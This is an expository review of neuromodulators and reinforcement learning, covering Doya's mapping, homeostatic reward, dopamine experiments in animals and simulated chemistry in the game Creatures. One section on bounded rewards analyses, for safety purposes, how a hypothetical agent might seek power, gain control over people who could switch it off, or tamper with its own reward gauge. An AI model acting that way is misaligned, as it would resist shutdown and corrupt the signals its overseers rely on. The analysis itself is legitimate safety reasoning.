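So an animal should learn quickly when the world may have changed and slowly when outcomes are merely variable. Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed that acetylcholine signals the variability an animal expects in familiar surroundings, and that noradrenaline signals the extra uncertainty that comes from a change. Lee and colleagues combine this idea with Doya's. In their simplest version,

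η = U / (U + C) and β = 1/U

where C is the uncertainty due to chance and U is the uncertainty due to the agent's ignorance, averaged over its possible actions in the formula for β. They estimate U by training several copies of an agent and measuring how much the copies disagree. If C is 4 and U is 1, the learning rate is 0.2 and β is 1. If the world changes and U rises to 4, the learning rate goes up to 0.5 and β falls to 0.25. The agent then learns faster and tries more alternatives until its copies agree again.

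### One chemical does not control one parameter

Lee and colleagues describe Doya's mapping as possibly too simple, and newer evidence makes a strict version hard to defend. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a review that grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) report that dopamine signals differ between brain regions and are more varied than a single prediction error. They also describe acetylcholine as affecting attention and the storage of memories as well as how readily connections change. The chemicals influence one another in ways that researchers are only beginning to understand. Zador and colleagues were not writing specifically against Doya, but their account weakens his mapping, because a chemical that has different effects in different regions cannot correspond to a single setting for the whole brain.

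Several chemicals can also affect the same parameter. Doya's own 2008 survey lists studies that link the discounting of delayed rewards to dopamine and noradrenaline as well as serotonin. The meta-analysis *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* found that both chemicals raised the value of rewards relative to the time or effort they required. *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* (Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern as "many-to-one", with several neuromodulators contributing to each task.

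A single neuromodulator can also affect several learning parameters, and Doya has revised his view of serotonin accordingly. *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021) proposes that serotonin signals how much time and how many resources an animal has. An animal with plenty of time can learn slowly, explore, wait for distant rewards and keep longer eligibility traces, while one with little time should do the opposite. On this view, serotonin shifts all four parameters at once, including the two that Doya originally assigned to noradrenaline and acetylcholine.

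Doya and colleagues' reasoning is partly evolutionary. The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs light, and serotonin levels are higher by day and in summer. They call the proposal a conjecture and accept that many observations do not fit it. It covers more of the evidence than the 2002 version but is harder to refute, because an effect on almost any parameter could support it. Lee and colleagues left serotonin out of their own agent because they judged the evidence on it too mixed.

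Noradrenaline's effect depends on timing, so the amount in a brain is not enough to predict whether choices will become more or less random. Doya based his claim on brief bursts, which accompany focused choices. A steadily high level accompanies distraction and exploration, so Lee and colleagues reverse the relationship. In their agent, more noradrenaline lowers β, making choices more random. *Pharmacological and pupillary evidence for the noradrenergic contribution to reinforcement learning* gives Doya's version some support. Patients with Parkinson's disease made less random choices after a single dose of atomoxetine, which slows the removal of noradrenaline. Their pupils also showed larger brief responses, which suggests larger bursts of noradrenaline.

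Doya's proposal works better as a list of settings a learning brain has to adjust than as a guide to which chemical adjusts each one. An engineer can use the list without knowing which chemical does what, because a simulated signal can change γ whether or not serotonin does.

### Reward as the fall in a need

Doya's four settings do not make cheese worth less to a rat that has just eaten. A simple way to do this is to let the value of food level off as the amount grows. Doya's survey gives the formula r/(r + Q), where r is the amount of the reward and Q sets how quickly its value levels off. If Q is 1, a reward of 1 has a value of 0.5, a reward of 9 has a value of 0.9, and no reward reaches a value of 1. But on this curve more food is always slightly better, whereas too much food can harm a real animal.

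Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin solved this problem by defining reward in terms of the state of the body, in a theory that they set out fully in 2014 and called homeostatic reinforcement learning. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near a suitable level, called the set point. The need, D, measures how far the body is from that point. The reward for an event is the amount by which the need falls:

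r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal's set point for energy is 10, and its need is the square of the distance between its energy level and that set point. The animal starts at a level of 4 and eats three meals, each adding 3.

| Meal | Level before | Level after | Need before | Need after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| Second | 7 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Third | 10 | 13 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

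The meals are identical, but the second is only one-third as rewarding as the first, and the third meal is a punishment. Because the need is squared, a hungrier animal gains more reward from the same food. For a very small bite, the reward is roughly twice the shortfall multiplied by the size of the bite.

One might worry that such an animal would starve itself for the pleasure of eating afterwards. The arithmetic rules this out. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the need at the start minus the need at the end, so an animal that goes from 10 down to 4 and back to 10 loses 36 and regains 36. With discounting, it does worse. If γ is 0.9 and the meal comes one step after the fall, the regained 36 is worth only 32.4, for a total of −3.6. In general,

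total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the need at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the needs after each step. The animal cannot change D₀. It therefore gets the most reward by keeping its later needs as small as possible, with the nearest ones counting most. This is Keramati and Gutkin's main result. As long as γ is below 1, an animal that seeks the most reward and one that tries to keep its body stable will do the same things.

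The theory also deals with several needs at once. Suppose an animal's food level is 7 and its water level is 4, and both have a set point of 10. A meal of 3 units gives a reward of 9 and a drink of 3 units gives 27, so the animal should drink. After that, a meal or another drink of the same size would give 9. The animal can thus change goals without a separate rule for switching.

Hormones can carry the information about needs that this theory requires. Fat cells release leptin into the blood, and when an animal has little fat, its leptin level falls. Certain cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate the body, then become more active and make the animal hungry. When the animal regains the fat, its leptin level rises and those cells become less active. Information of this kind also seems to reach the neuromodulators. *Neuromodulator Dynamics Underlying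 Associative Learning in the Ventral Striatum's Olfactory Tubercle* reports that dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline activity in one part of the striatum varied with an animal's internal state.

### How old values keep up with new needs

Changing the reward does not immediately change what an animal has learned. A hungry rat that presses a lever for a meal of 3 units might learn to expect a reward of 27. Once the rat is full, the next meal will bring a reward of −9, but the stored value is still 27. Under the temporal-difference rule, the rat would have to overeat several times before it stopped pressing.

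Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and AI, treats this as a central unsolved problem in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*. Animals do much better than the simple rule predicts. He cites experiments in which animals that had always disliked very salty water sought it out as soon as they became short of salt. They had never been short of salt before, so they could not have learned from experience that it would now be good for them.

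Millidge suggests that the brain learns a separate value for each need and adds these values up using weights that reflect the body's current state. Suppose one path has a value of 5 for food and 1 for water, and another has a value of 1 for food and 4 for water. A hungry animal might give food a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0.2, making the first path worth 5.2 and the second 1.8. If the animal becomes thirsty and the weights swap, the first path is worth 2 and the second 4.2, so the animal switches paths without any new learning. The sum is only an approximation unless the animal would behave the same way after its first step whatever its needs.

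Readers of the essay proposed other explanations. Some suggested that the brain treats hunger as another input, like sight, and learns what to do when hungry and when full. That could explain responses to hunger, but not an animal's first response to a lack of salt. Another suggestion was that the animal imagines the taste of salt and how it would feel. Millidge thinks a simpler mechanism is more likely, because insects also adjust their behaviour to their needs and have no cortex to plan with. The salt experiments fit both the simpler mechanism and the idea that the animal imagines the taste.

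### Are bounded rewards safer?

Millidge also argues that homeostasis could make artificial agents safer. An agent whose reward has no upper limit can usually get more of whatever it wants with more money, computers or influence, so agents with very different goals could all have reason to seek power. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. A homeostatic agent has needs that can be satisfied. If the required level is easy to reach, and especially if a wide range of levels is acceptable, the agent gains little from more power.

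Millidge also applies his argument to the control of artificial agents. If simple circuits in the hypothalamus can redirect a large, complicated brain from food to water, engineers might be able to build agents whose goals people could change while the agents are running. People could then correct a faulty reward function without retraining the agent, or make the agent stop when it was unsure what its designers wanted. He admits that standard methods do not yet produce such agents and that the evidence from large networks is speculative.

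The difficulty with the first part is that an agent can satisfy a bounded goal today and still be uncertain about tomorrow. Suppose a machine's energy level is at its set point of 10. Each day there is a 1% chance that the power fails and the level drops to 4 for that day, which gives a need of 36, so the expected need is 0.36 a day. A backup generator that halves the risk reduces this to 0.18, and a second reduces it to 0.09. Because the expected need never reaches 0, the machine always has something to gain from another generator, a guard for the generators, or control over the people who might switch it off, and it could go to extremes to protect a modest goal.

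How far the agent goes depends on how much effort protection takes and how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose building a generator takes effort that adds 0.05 to the need once. An agent that considers only one day builds two generators, since a third would reduce the need by only 0.045. But generators keep working, so an agent with a daily discount factor of 0.99 counts each daily reduction about a hundred times over and builds nine. The discount factor therefore affects the safety of a bounded reward as well as the choice between a small reward and a large one. Accepting a wide range of energy levels would not help much here either, because a level of 4 would probably still fall outside it.

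Even so, the bounded agent stops adding generators, because each one is worth half as much as the one before. An agent that earned a fixed reward for every unit of energy would have as much reason to collect the thousandth unit as the first. Bounded rewards do not remove the incentive to seek power, but they probably reduce it, at least when protection takes a lot of resources and the agent is not very patient.

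An agent that settles for any outcome above a threshold is not clearly safe either. *Satisficers Tend To Seek Power* argues that such agents can still seek power in theory. Roughly, an agent with more power can reach more outcomes, so more of the outcomes that are good enough may require power. In a reply to Millidge, the post's writer made the same argument but doubted that it applies to the real systems that people describe as content with enough.

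Humans also show the limits of such controls. Millidge notes that people rarely fight their bodily needs directly, but some find ways around the signals, and he thinks many would remove the limits on their own pleasure if they could. An artificial agent might similarly learn to interfere with the gauge that measures its energy, since a false reading of 10 would earn the same reward as a real one. Another reader pointed out that the ability to change an agent's goals protects people only while they still control the agent.

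## Experiments on animals: what dopamine, serotonin and hormones do to learning

In the theories so far, dopamine carries a prediction error that changes recently active connections. Experimenters can test this by recording dopamine while an animal learns, or by adding or removing dopamine to see whether this changes what the animal learns. The recordings came first and made the theory famous, but only the interventions can show that dopamine causes learning. Some interventions have produced results that the theory did not predict.

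### From recordings to interventions

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that dopamine neurons signal errors in reward prediction, using recordings from single neurons in the midbrains of macaque monkeys. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons fired more when the monkey got an unexpected reward or noticed a cue for one. These neurons fired no differently when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. The errors in temporal-difference learning follow the same pattern. The bursts of firing last one or two tenths of a second, according to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*.

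The match was good, but it was only a correlation. The dopamine neurons might have caused the learning, or they might have responded to surprise while other cells caused it. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a review, describes how researchers used optogenetics to test which was true. They breed rats or mice whose dopamine neurons carry a genetic marker, then inject a virus that makes only those neurons produce a light-sensitive protein. One such protein makes a neuron fire when light reaches it, and another silences it. An experimenter can then add or remove a burst of dopamine at any chosen moment by sending light through a thin optical fibre in the brain.

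In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used this method to study blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new cue if an old one already predicts the reward. They taught rats that one cue preceded sugar water, then presented it together with a second cue. When they used light to make the dopamine neurons fire as the sugar arrived, the rats later responded more to the second cue on its own. The rats had received no extra sugar, but the light had artificially supplied the prediction error that is missing when a reward is already expected.

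In other experiments, animals learned to press levers or poke their noses into holes for light-triggered dopamine, and they avoided places where light had silenced their dopamine neurons. *Recent advances* describes an experiment in which monkeys got juice after each of two images, with light-triggered dopamine added after only one. Their dopamine neurons came to respond more strongly to that image, and the monkeys began to prefer it within 20 to 25 repetitions. In an experiment by Pan Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, mice kept adjusting their choices to get just a burst of dopamine and a sound, without any juice. A model that learns a value for each action described those choices well.

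The timing of dopamine matters as much as the amount. In *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, mice made choices about images to earn water, and the researchers changed dopamine either when the image appeared or when the mouse learned the outcome. Dopamine at the image reflects how much reward the mouse expects, while dopamine at the outcome reflects the error in that expectation. Only the changes at the outcome affected learning. The eligibility trace may explain why. In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues measured this trace in slices of striatum and found that dopamine enlarges a synapse only within about two seconds of the start of the synapse's activity. Because a slice cannot learn a task, the link between those enlarged synapses and an animal's later choices remains an inference.

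There is also some doubt about what the animal learns. In the standard theory, a burst of dopamine adds value to whatever preceded it. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which researchers used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned which events followed which, sometimes with a reward and sometimes without. The rats associated the cues more strongly with the particular events that followed, even when those events had no value, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. Such a rat has learned something like "the tone means the light", which is more specific than "the tone is good". The monkeys' preference is easier to explain in terms of value, so dopamine may support both kinds of learning, depending on the task.

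### Serotonin as a brake

Cardozo Pinto, Pomrenze and colleagues (2025) found in *Opponent control of reinforcement by striatal dopamine and serotonin* that when a mouse got a reward, dopamine rose and serotonin fell in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum. They bred mice in which they could control the dopamine and serotonin neurons separately in the same animal, and used light to weaken these responses while the mice learned that a cue predicted a reward. Weakening either response alone impaired learning modestly, but weakening both severely disrupted it. When the researchers produced both responses artificially, the mice formed new associations, and the combination reinforced behaviour more powerfully than either response alone.

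So learning seems to depend on the fall in serotonin as well as the rise in dopamine. But mice with both responses weakened also drank less sugar water. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine gas pedal and serotonin brake team up to accelerate learning*, Daniel Cardozo Pinto suggests that the sugar gave these mice less pleasure and was therefore less reinforcing. Drinking is a poor measure of pleasure, though, and the mice may have just wanted the sugar less. In either case, the treatment may have made the sugar less rewarding without impairing the mice's ability to learn. The results also fit poorly with Doya's original mapping, in which serotonin sets the discount factor, because here serotonin seems to oppose the reinforcing signal itself.

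### Oestrogen and the size of the error

Oestrogen is a hormone in the strict sense, because the ovaries release it into the blood. In female rats, its level rises and falls over a cycle of four or five days. *Reinforcement learning across the rat estrous cycle* (2019) found that how female rats learn from uncertain rewards varies over this cycle. Christine Constantinople's group at New York University then looked for the mechanism, using a task in which the size of the reward changed. The Transmitter's *Sex hormone boosts female rats' sensitivity to unexpected rewards* reports that when estradiol, the main form of oestrogen, was at its peak, female rats adjusted faster than at other times in the cycle, and faster than males. They also released more dopamine when they got an unexpected reward.

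The explanation involves proteins called transporters, which carry dopamine back into the cells that released it. *Estrogenic control of reward prediction errors and reinforcement learning* (2024), the preprint of the study, reports that estradiol reduces these proteins in the nucleus accumbens. With fewer transporters, released dopamine should last longer and reach a higher level. When the researchers suppressed oestrogen's activity, the rats learned less from rewards, but SciTechDaily reports that their decision-making did not change. So the hormone seems to affect learning in particular, rather than making the rats more alert or capable in general.

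Oestrogen makes the learning system respond more strongly to all rewards for as long as its level stays high, but it carries no information about any particular reward. If it enlarges every error, it has the same effect as a higher learning rate, so a rat would reach the correct expectation sooner without ending up expecting too much. Constantinople suggests that the finding may help explain why the symptoms of psychiatric disorders vary with hormone levels, but an experiment on healthy rats cannot test that.

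### Looking forward or looking back

Neuroscientists now broadly accept that dopamine affects learning, but they disagree about what it measures. Temporal-difference learning looks forward: the animal learns how much reward to expect after a cue. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues, in Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, proposed that animals learn by looking back. In their model, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), an animal that gets a reward updates its estimate of how often the cue comes before rewards. It then converts this into a prediction using Bayes' rule:

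p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose that in one hour a mouse hears a tone 18 times and gets 10 rewards, 9 of them just after the tone. Looking back, the tone came before 90% of the rewards. Multiplying 0.9 by 10/18, the ratio of rewards to tones, gives 0.5. This is the forward prediction, since 9 of the 18 tones were followed by a reward. Both approaches give the same answer here, but they update it at different moments. ANCCR also differs in the role it gives dopamine, which helps the animal learn what causes rewards instead of carrying a prediction error.

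One way to test the two accounts is to give free rewards. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, taught mice that odour A led to water 75% of the time and that odour B never did. On 40% of trials there was no odour and no water. The researchers then gave two groups water on 75% of these blank trials. One group of 11 mice got it without warning, and a group of 12 got it after a third odour, C. Another six mice continued as before.

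Odour A still predicted water just as well as it had at the start, but the mice that got unannounced water licked less and less in response to it over five sessions, while the mice that got announced water kept licking as before. The dopamine response to odour A fell sharply in the first group and only slightly in the second, although the researchers recorded dopamine in just eight and five mice respectively. Both groups received the same amount of water, so the difference was not due to one group being less thirsty.

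This is hard to explain with ANCCR. Half of all rewards followed odour A in both groups, so a mouse that looked back from its rewards would have found the same pattern in either group. A common forward-looking measure, the chance of water with odour A minus the chance without it, is also the same for both groups (0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25).

Temporal-difference learning can explain the result, because the error when an odour appears depends on what the mouse expected just before. Suppose odour A has a value of 0.75 and the wait between trials has a value of zero. Ignoring discounting, the odour then produces an error of 0.75. If unannounced water raises the value of the wait to 0.3, the error falls to 0.45, even though the odour predicts water as well as before. The mice that got free water licked more between trials, as we would expect if they had learned to anticipate water then.

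However, the theory succeeds only with the right assumptions about what a mouse knows while it waits. Qian and colleagues first tried a model that represented nothing between trials, and it predicted no change in either group. A model that tracked time perfectly predicted a fall in both groups, because the extra water came at the same moments whether or not an odour announced it. A model with a different representation of the wait made the correct prediction. A critic could fairly object that being free to choose the representation would let the theory fit almost any result. In the theory's defence, artificial networks that the researchers trained with temporal-difference errors developed a similar representation without anyone designing it.

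### Rarer rewards teach more

Namboodiri's laboratory has since found evidence against the standard forward-looking models. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) studied how much a mouse learns from each reward. They played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone, gave them a drop of sugar water a second later, and varied the gap before the next tone. They counted a mouse as having learned once it began to lick after the tone but before the sugar water arrived.

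| Gap before the next tone | Mice | Pairings per day | Average pairings before learning | Pairings × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 6 | 100 | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 19 | 50 | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 6 | 11 | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 19 | 6 | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 5 | 2 | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When rewards were 30 seconds to 10 minutes apart, all the groups needed about an hour and a half of training. A mouse that got one-tenth as many rewards learned about ten times as much from each one. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after about 36 pairings with one-minute gaps and 3.6 with ten-minute gaps. The rule did not hold for one-hour gaps, where it predicted learning after 1.3 pairings but the mice needed 3.6. The rule also applied to punishment. When the researchers tripled the time between electric shocks,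 mice learned to freeze at the warning tone after about one-third as many shocks.

Burke and colleagues tested the main mundane explanations for this result. Mice that got six rewards a day with one-minute gaps learned no faster per reward than mice that got 50, so having few rewards a day does not seem to explain the result, whether by keeping mice thirstier or by giving them more nights to consolidate each memory. The six-reward mice did no better when they also spent another 55 minutes in the apparatus without rewards. Frequent tones were not the problem either, because mice with ten-minute gaps learned just as quickly when they heard a different, meaningless tone about once a minute.

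Extra rewards of another kind had little effect on how quickly mice learned. Some mice with ten-minute gaps between servings of sugar water also got chocolate milk twice in each gap. If the chocolate milk had counted too, they should have needed about 27 pairings to learn about the tone, but they needed only 12. That was slightly more than the 8.5 expected if only sugar water counted, so the mice may have partly confused the two sweet liquids.

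The most surprising experiment separated the time between rewards from the time between tones. The tones came about a minute apart, but only half of them led to sugar, so the rewards came about two minutes apart. The mice that learned needed 45 rewards, compared with 94 when every tone led to sugar, so they heard nearly the same number of tones in both cases. Taking away half the rewards therefore did not slow the start of learning, although these mice licked less in the end and two of the ten never learned to lick. When only one tone in ten led to sugar, the dopamine response appeared after a median of five rewards.

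ANCCR predicts this pattern, but the Rescorla-Wagner and temporal-difference rules don't, because in them the modeller has to choose the learning rate. In ANCCR, the mouse needs to estimate how often the cue precedes a reward and how common rewards and cues are, and the two estimates should cover the same stretch of the past. The mouse updates the first estimate only when a reward arrives, so its learning rate should depend on the time between rewards. A mouse that averages over the last hour should use a learning rate of about 1/60 when it gets 60 rewards an hour and 1/6 when it gets 6.

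The evidence for the rule is stronger than the evidence for the model that explains it. When Burke and colleagues fitted several models to the mice's licking, ANCCR did far better than an ordinary temporal-difference model. A temporal-difference model with the learning rate set in proportion to the time between rewards came much closer, with about one-sixteenth of ANCCR's support on a standard statistical measure. They reasonably object that this setting has no basis in the theory, but that doesn't prove that animals learn by looking back, and Qian and colleagues' mice did not behave as ANCCR predicts. Some of Burke and colleagues' groups were also small, and the group sizes they list add up to 126 mice, although they give the total as 101.

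Any explanation needs something that lasts much longer than an eligibility trace. A trace that fades within seconds can connect the tone to the sugar, but it cannot measure the ten minutes since the last drop. The brain must keep track of how often each kind of reward comes, and nobody has yet shown how.

Burke and colleagues report another problem for the standard theory. Once a tone predicts sugar, the absence of sugar after the tone should produce a negative error. In mice that got sugar after half the tones, the dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip in dopamine when sugar was missing appeared only after about 107. In simple temporal-difference models, the two should develop together, or the dip should come first. A model in which the animal learns the reward's timing separately and later might explain the delay.

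### A circuit that computes the difference

If the brain uses temporal-difference learning, it has to subtract an earlier value from a later one somewhere. In a preprint, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) claim to have found where. They first trained five mice using light-triggered dopamine in place of a natural reward. A pulse of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens followed one odour on 75% of trials and never followed another. Over days of training, the mice's own dopamine began to rise at the first odour and to dip when the pulse did not come. Their response to an expected pulse shrank. Three control mice without the light-sensitive protein showed no such changes.

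The odour also began to produce a stronger response in accumbens cells that carry the D1 dopamine receptor. These cells remained more active throughout the trial, as expected if they stored the odour's value. The researchers then used light to activate the D1 cells in seven patterns in mice that had not learned the task. Dopamine rose when the activity began and fell below its resting level when the activity stopped, so it followed the change in the D1 cells' activity more than the activity itself. Because these mice had learned nothing about the light pulses, the circuit seems to compute this change without training.

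A simple two-part response accounted for most of the data. Each burst of D1 activity first raises dopamine, within a tenth of a second, and then lowers it. Dopamine therefore rises when the activity begins, because only the first effect is present, and falls when it stops, because only the second remains. During long, steady activity, the second effect slightly outweighs the first, and dopamine settles just below its resting level.

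The theory predicts this last detail. If the value stays at 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the error is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. A stronger second effect corresponds to a lower discount factor, so an animal's patience could depend partly on the balance between the two effects. Campbell and colleagues estimated a discount factor of 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. Other researchers have measured values of about 0.56 and 0.9 in mice doing tasks with delays.

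The circuit also matters for natural rewards. The researchers taught other mice that an odour predicted water, then temporarily silenced the region of the accumbens that contains the D1 cells. Dopamine responded less to the odour and much more to the water that followed it, but its response to unexpected water did not change. That is what should happen if the accumbens supplies the expected reward that the brain subtracts from the actual one.

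These results are good evidence that the circuit can compute a temporal-difference error, but they show less about how much ordinary learning depends on it. The dips and odour responses that the mice learned from light-triggered dopamine were only about 5% as large as their response to unexpected water. An explanation based on this circuit must also account for the late dips that Burke and colleagues found. If the D1 cells raise dopamine when they become active and lower it when they stop, one might expect the odour response and the dip to appear together. They could appear separately if the cells at first responded only briefly to the cue and later learned to stay active until the reward was due. No experiment has tested that explanation.

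### Could the signal be movement?

Konstantin Bakhurin and colleagues (2025) argue that both sides have misread the signal and that dopamine neurons control the force an animal exerts. A mouse whose head is fixed in place still pushes forwards or backwards when a cue or reward arrives, and how it pushes changes as it learns. If dopamine follows these forces, a change in the mouse's movement could make dopamine appear to signal a prediction error. Many conditioning experiments measure only licking, so they could easily miss such a change.

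Movement is a serious alternative explanation for many of the recordings, but it does not explain everything. When Campbell and colleagues silenced the accumbens, the mice moved their mouths more in response to both expected and unexpected water, but dopamine increased only for the expected water. When they trained mice with light-triggered dopamine, the neural changes appeared even in mice that did not visibly move differently after the odour. Burke and colleagues also found normal dopamine responses to the tone in two mice that never learned to lick for it. These results weaken the movement explanation but do not rule it out, because videos and lick counts might miss small forces.

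Dopamine often rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward, even one it fully expects, which seems odd for a prediction error. In a 2020 experiment, Kim and colleagues had mice approach a reward along a virtual corridor and sometimes moved them suddenly to a point further along. Dopamine rose sharply, and it rose more when the mice were moved further. The mice had not run that distance, so their position on the screen must have mattered. The result suggests that dopamine reflects changes in value, though theorists still disagree about why the gradual rise persists in experienced animals.

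Movement also cannot easily explain the results of the interventions. Steinberg's rats learned about a cue because of dopamine they had received earlier, and their response when they met the cue again shows that the change lasted. Dopamine could influence both movement and learning, which would make the recordings difficult to interpret but would not cast doubt on the learning.

### Does dopamine carry the error or set the learning rate?

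Even if dopamine causes learning, it might not carry the prediction error. The learning rule multiplies the error by the learning rate, so if doubling dopamine makes an animal learn twice as much, the experimenter cannot tell whether the dopamine changed the error or the learning rate.

In 2024, Constantinople's group tried to separate the prediction error from the learning rate, using rats in a task where the available rewards changed without warning. The rats learned faster just after a change, as they should when their old expectations have become unreliable. Dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens tracked the size of the error whether the rats were learning quickly or slowly. This suggests that dopamine signals the error and that something else sets the learning rate.

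Grima and colleagues (2026), in *A global dopaminergic learning rate enables adaptive foraging across many options*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same part of the brain. They let thirsty, untrained mice choose among six places around an arena about two metres across that provided water with different probabilities. Within tens of minutes, the mice matched their visits to the chances of getting water. A model with one changing learning rate, shared by all six places, reproduced their behaviour. Dopamine in the accumbens core followed this learning rate more closely than it followed the errors at individual places. When the researchers used light to raise or lower dopamine, the mice learned more or less, by about as much as the model predicted.

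Differences between the two tasks might explain the disagreement. The rats were experienced and had to notice when familiar conditions had changed, while the mice were exploring somewhere new. A signal shared by six places also differs from an adjustment after each change in a single task. But the difference between learning a new place and using a known one cannot be the whole explanation, because Coddington (2023) also found evidence that dopamine sets the learning rate in mice learning an ordinary conditioning task. The size of a mouse's early dopamine response to rewards was related to how its behaviour developed, but not to how the cue's value seemed to develop. The effects of changing dopamine fitted a model in which it sets the learning rate, not one in which it carries an error.

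Foraging is not the deciding factor either. In *Dopaminergic reward signals shape foraging decisions through learned value expectations*, Kingsbury, May and Uchida (2026) studied mice deciding when to leave one source of water and look for another. They found that dopamine in the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, signaled a temporal-difference error. Differences between tasks, models or nearby groups of cells could all contribute to the conflict.

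Two findings favour the view that at least part of what dopamine carries is an error, rather than only a learning rate. First, dopamine falls below its resting level when an expected reward fails to come, which fits an error because errors can be negative. Learning rates can't be, so if dopamine only set the rate, another signal would have to determine whether the association was strengthened or weakened. Second, Steinberg's rats learned when dopamine was added to a fully expected reward. If dopamine only set the rate, they should have learned nothing, because a learning rate multiplied by an error of 0 is 0. Someone who favours the learning-rate account could reply that another part of the brain still registered a small error, which the extra dopamine magnified. This is possible, but it requires an additional error signal that nobody has identified.

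### Where the likeness to reinforcement learning holds

The best-supported similarity between dopamine and artificial reward signals is that a brief burst of dopamine after an event can reinforce what came just before it. Interventions in mice, rats and monkeys all show this, and the finding holds whether the burst represents a prediction error, a learning rate or a judgement about causes. The patterns Schultz, Dayan and Montague described are also real, although researchers disagree about what produces them. Campbell and colleagues' circuit makes it more likely that at least part of the dopamine system calculates something close to a temporal-difference error.

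It is much less clear that animals use the rest of the algorithm. They may learn which event follows which instead of storing a single value for each cue, and serotonin and oestrogen both influence how much they learn from a reward. The clearest difference is in how learning depends on the number of rewards. An ordinary temporal-difference learner with a fixed learning rate will usually learn a cue's value sooner if it gets ten times as many rewards in an hour. Burke and colleagues found that mice did not learn sooner when they got more rewards per hour, with gaps between rewards ranging from 30 seconds to 10 minutes.

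## Artificial agents built with simulated hormones and reward chemicals

Neuroscientists still disagree about whether dopamine carries an error signal or sets the learning rate, partly because nobody can read the equation a brain follows. In an artificial agent, the engineer writes the equation, so anyone can check what a simulated chemical does. The engineer can also build the same agent without the chemical and see whether it does worse. People have been building agents with simulated chemicals since the 1990s, but few have made that comparison.

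### Creatures: a chemistry for virtual pets

*Creatures* (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996) describes a computer game of the same name, in which players raise and breed small two-legged animals. Players use a hand-shaped mouse pointer to stroke a creature as a reward or slap it as a punishment. Each creature has a network of about 1,000 neurons and 5,000 connections, and a set of simulated chemicals. Each chemical is only a label with a concentration. About 320 genes specify how the chemicals react, which parts of the brain respond to them, and much else about the creature.

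Most of the neurons (640 of them) detect combinations of up to four features of the creature's situation. They connect to 16 action cells, each of which represents an action, such as walking west or activating the object the creature is looking at. An action cell adds up its excitatory inputs and subtracts its inhibitory ones. The creature performs the action whose cell is most active.

Learning changes the connections to the action cells. Each connection has an eligibility trace, called its "susceptibility", which rises when the connection carries a signal to an action cell that is firing, and then decays. Each connection also has a fast weight and a slow weight. The fast weight controls behaviour and jumps after each reward or punishment. The two weights then drift towards each other, the slow one more slowly, so the slow weight averages over many episodes. Grand and colleagues wanted a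 creature to avoid repeating a mistake straight away without concluding from one bad experience that the action is always bad.

Strokes and slaps do not change the weights directly. They first change the creature's drives, which are chemicals that represent needs such as hunger or the avoidance of pain. The reactions are:

drive reducer + drive → Reward

drive raiser → drive + Punishment

Suppose a creature sees a ball and pushes it. One excitatory connection from "ball" to "push" has a weight of 0.40 and one inhibitory connection has a weight of 0.20, so the sight of the ball supports pushing by 0.20. Both connections become susceptible when the creature pushes. By the time the player responds, their susceptibility has fallen from 1 to 0.5. (Grand and colleagues give no quantities for this process, so these numbers are invented.)

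Stroking the creature releases a drive reducer. Grand and colleagues do not specify which drive it lowers, but suppose it is loneliness. Twenty units of the reducer lower loneliness from 60 to 40 and produce 20 units of Reward. The Reward chemical reaches all the excitatory connections to the action cells but changes only the susceptible ones. If each unit adds 0.01 times the susceptibility, a connection with a susceptibility of 0.5 gains 0.10, which raises its fast weight from 0.40 to 0.50.

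If the player slaps the creature instead, this releases a drive raiser. Twenty units of the drive raiser add 20 to a drive such as pain and produce 20 units of Punishment, which acts on inhibitory connections. The inhibitory fast weight rises from 0.20 to 0.30.

The fast and slow weights then move toward each other. If the fast weight moves nine times as quickly, they meet a tenth of the way up the jump, at 0.41 after the stroke or 0.21 after the slap.

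| | Support for pushing before | Just after | Once the weights settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Slap | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

One slap therefore halves the support for pushing the ball, but almost all of the effect wears off. Ten strokes, with enough time between them for the weights to settle, would raise the support to 0.30 permanently.

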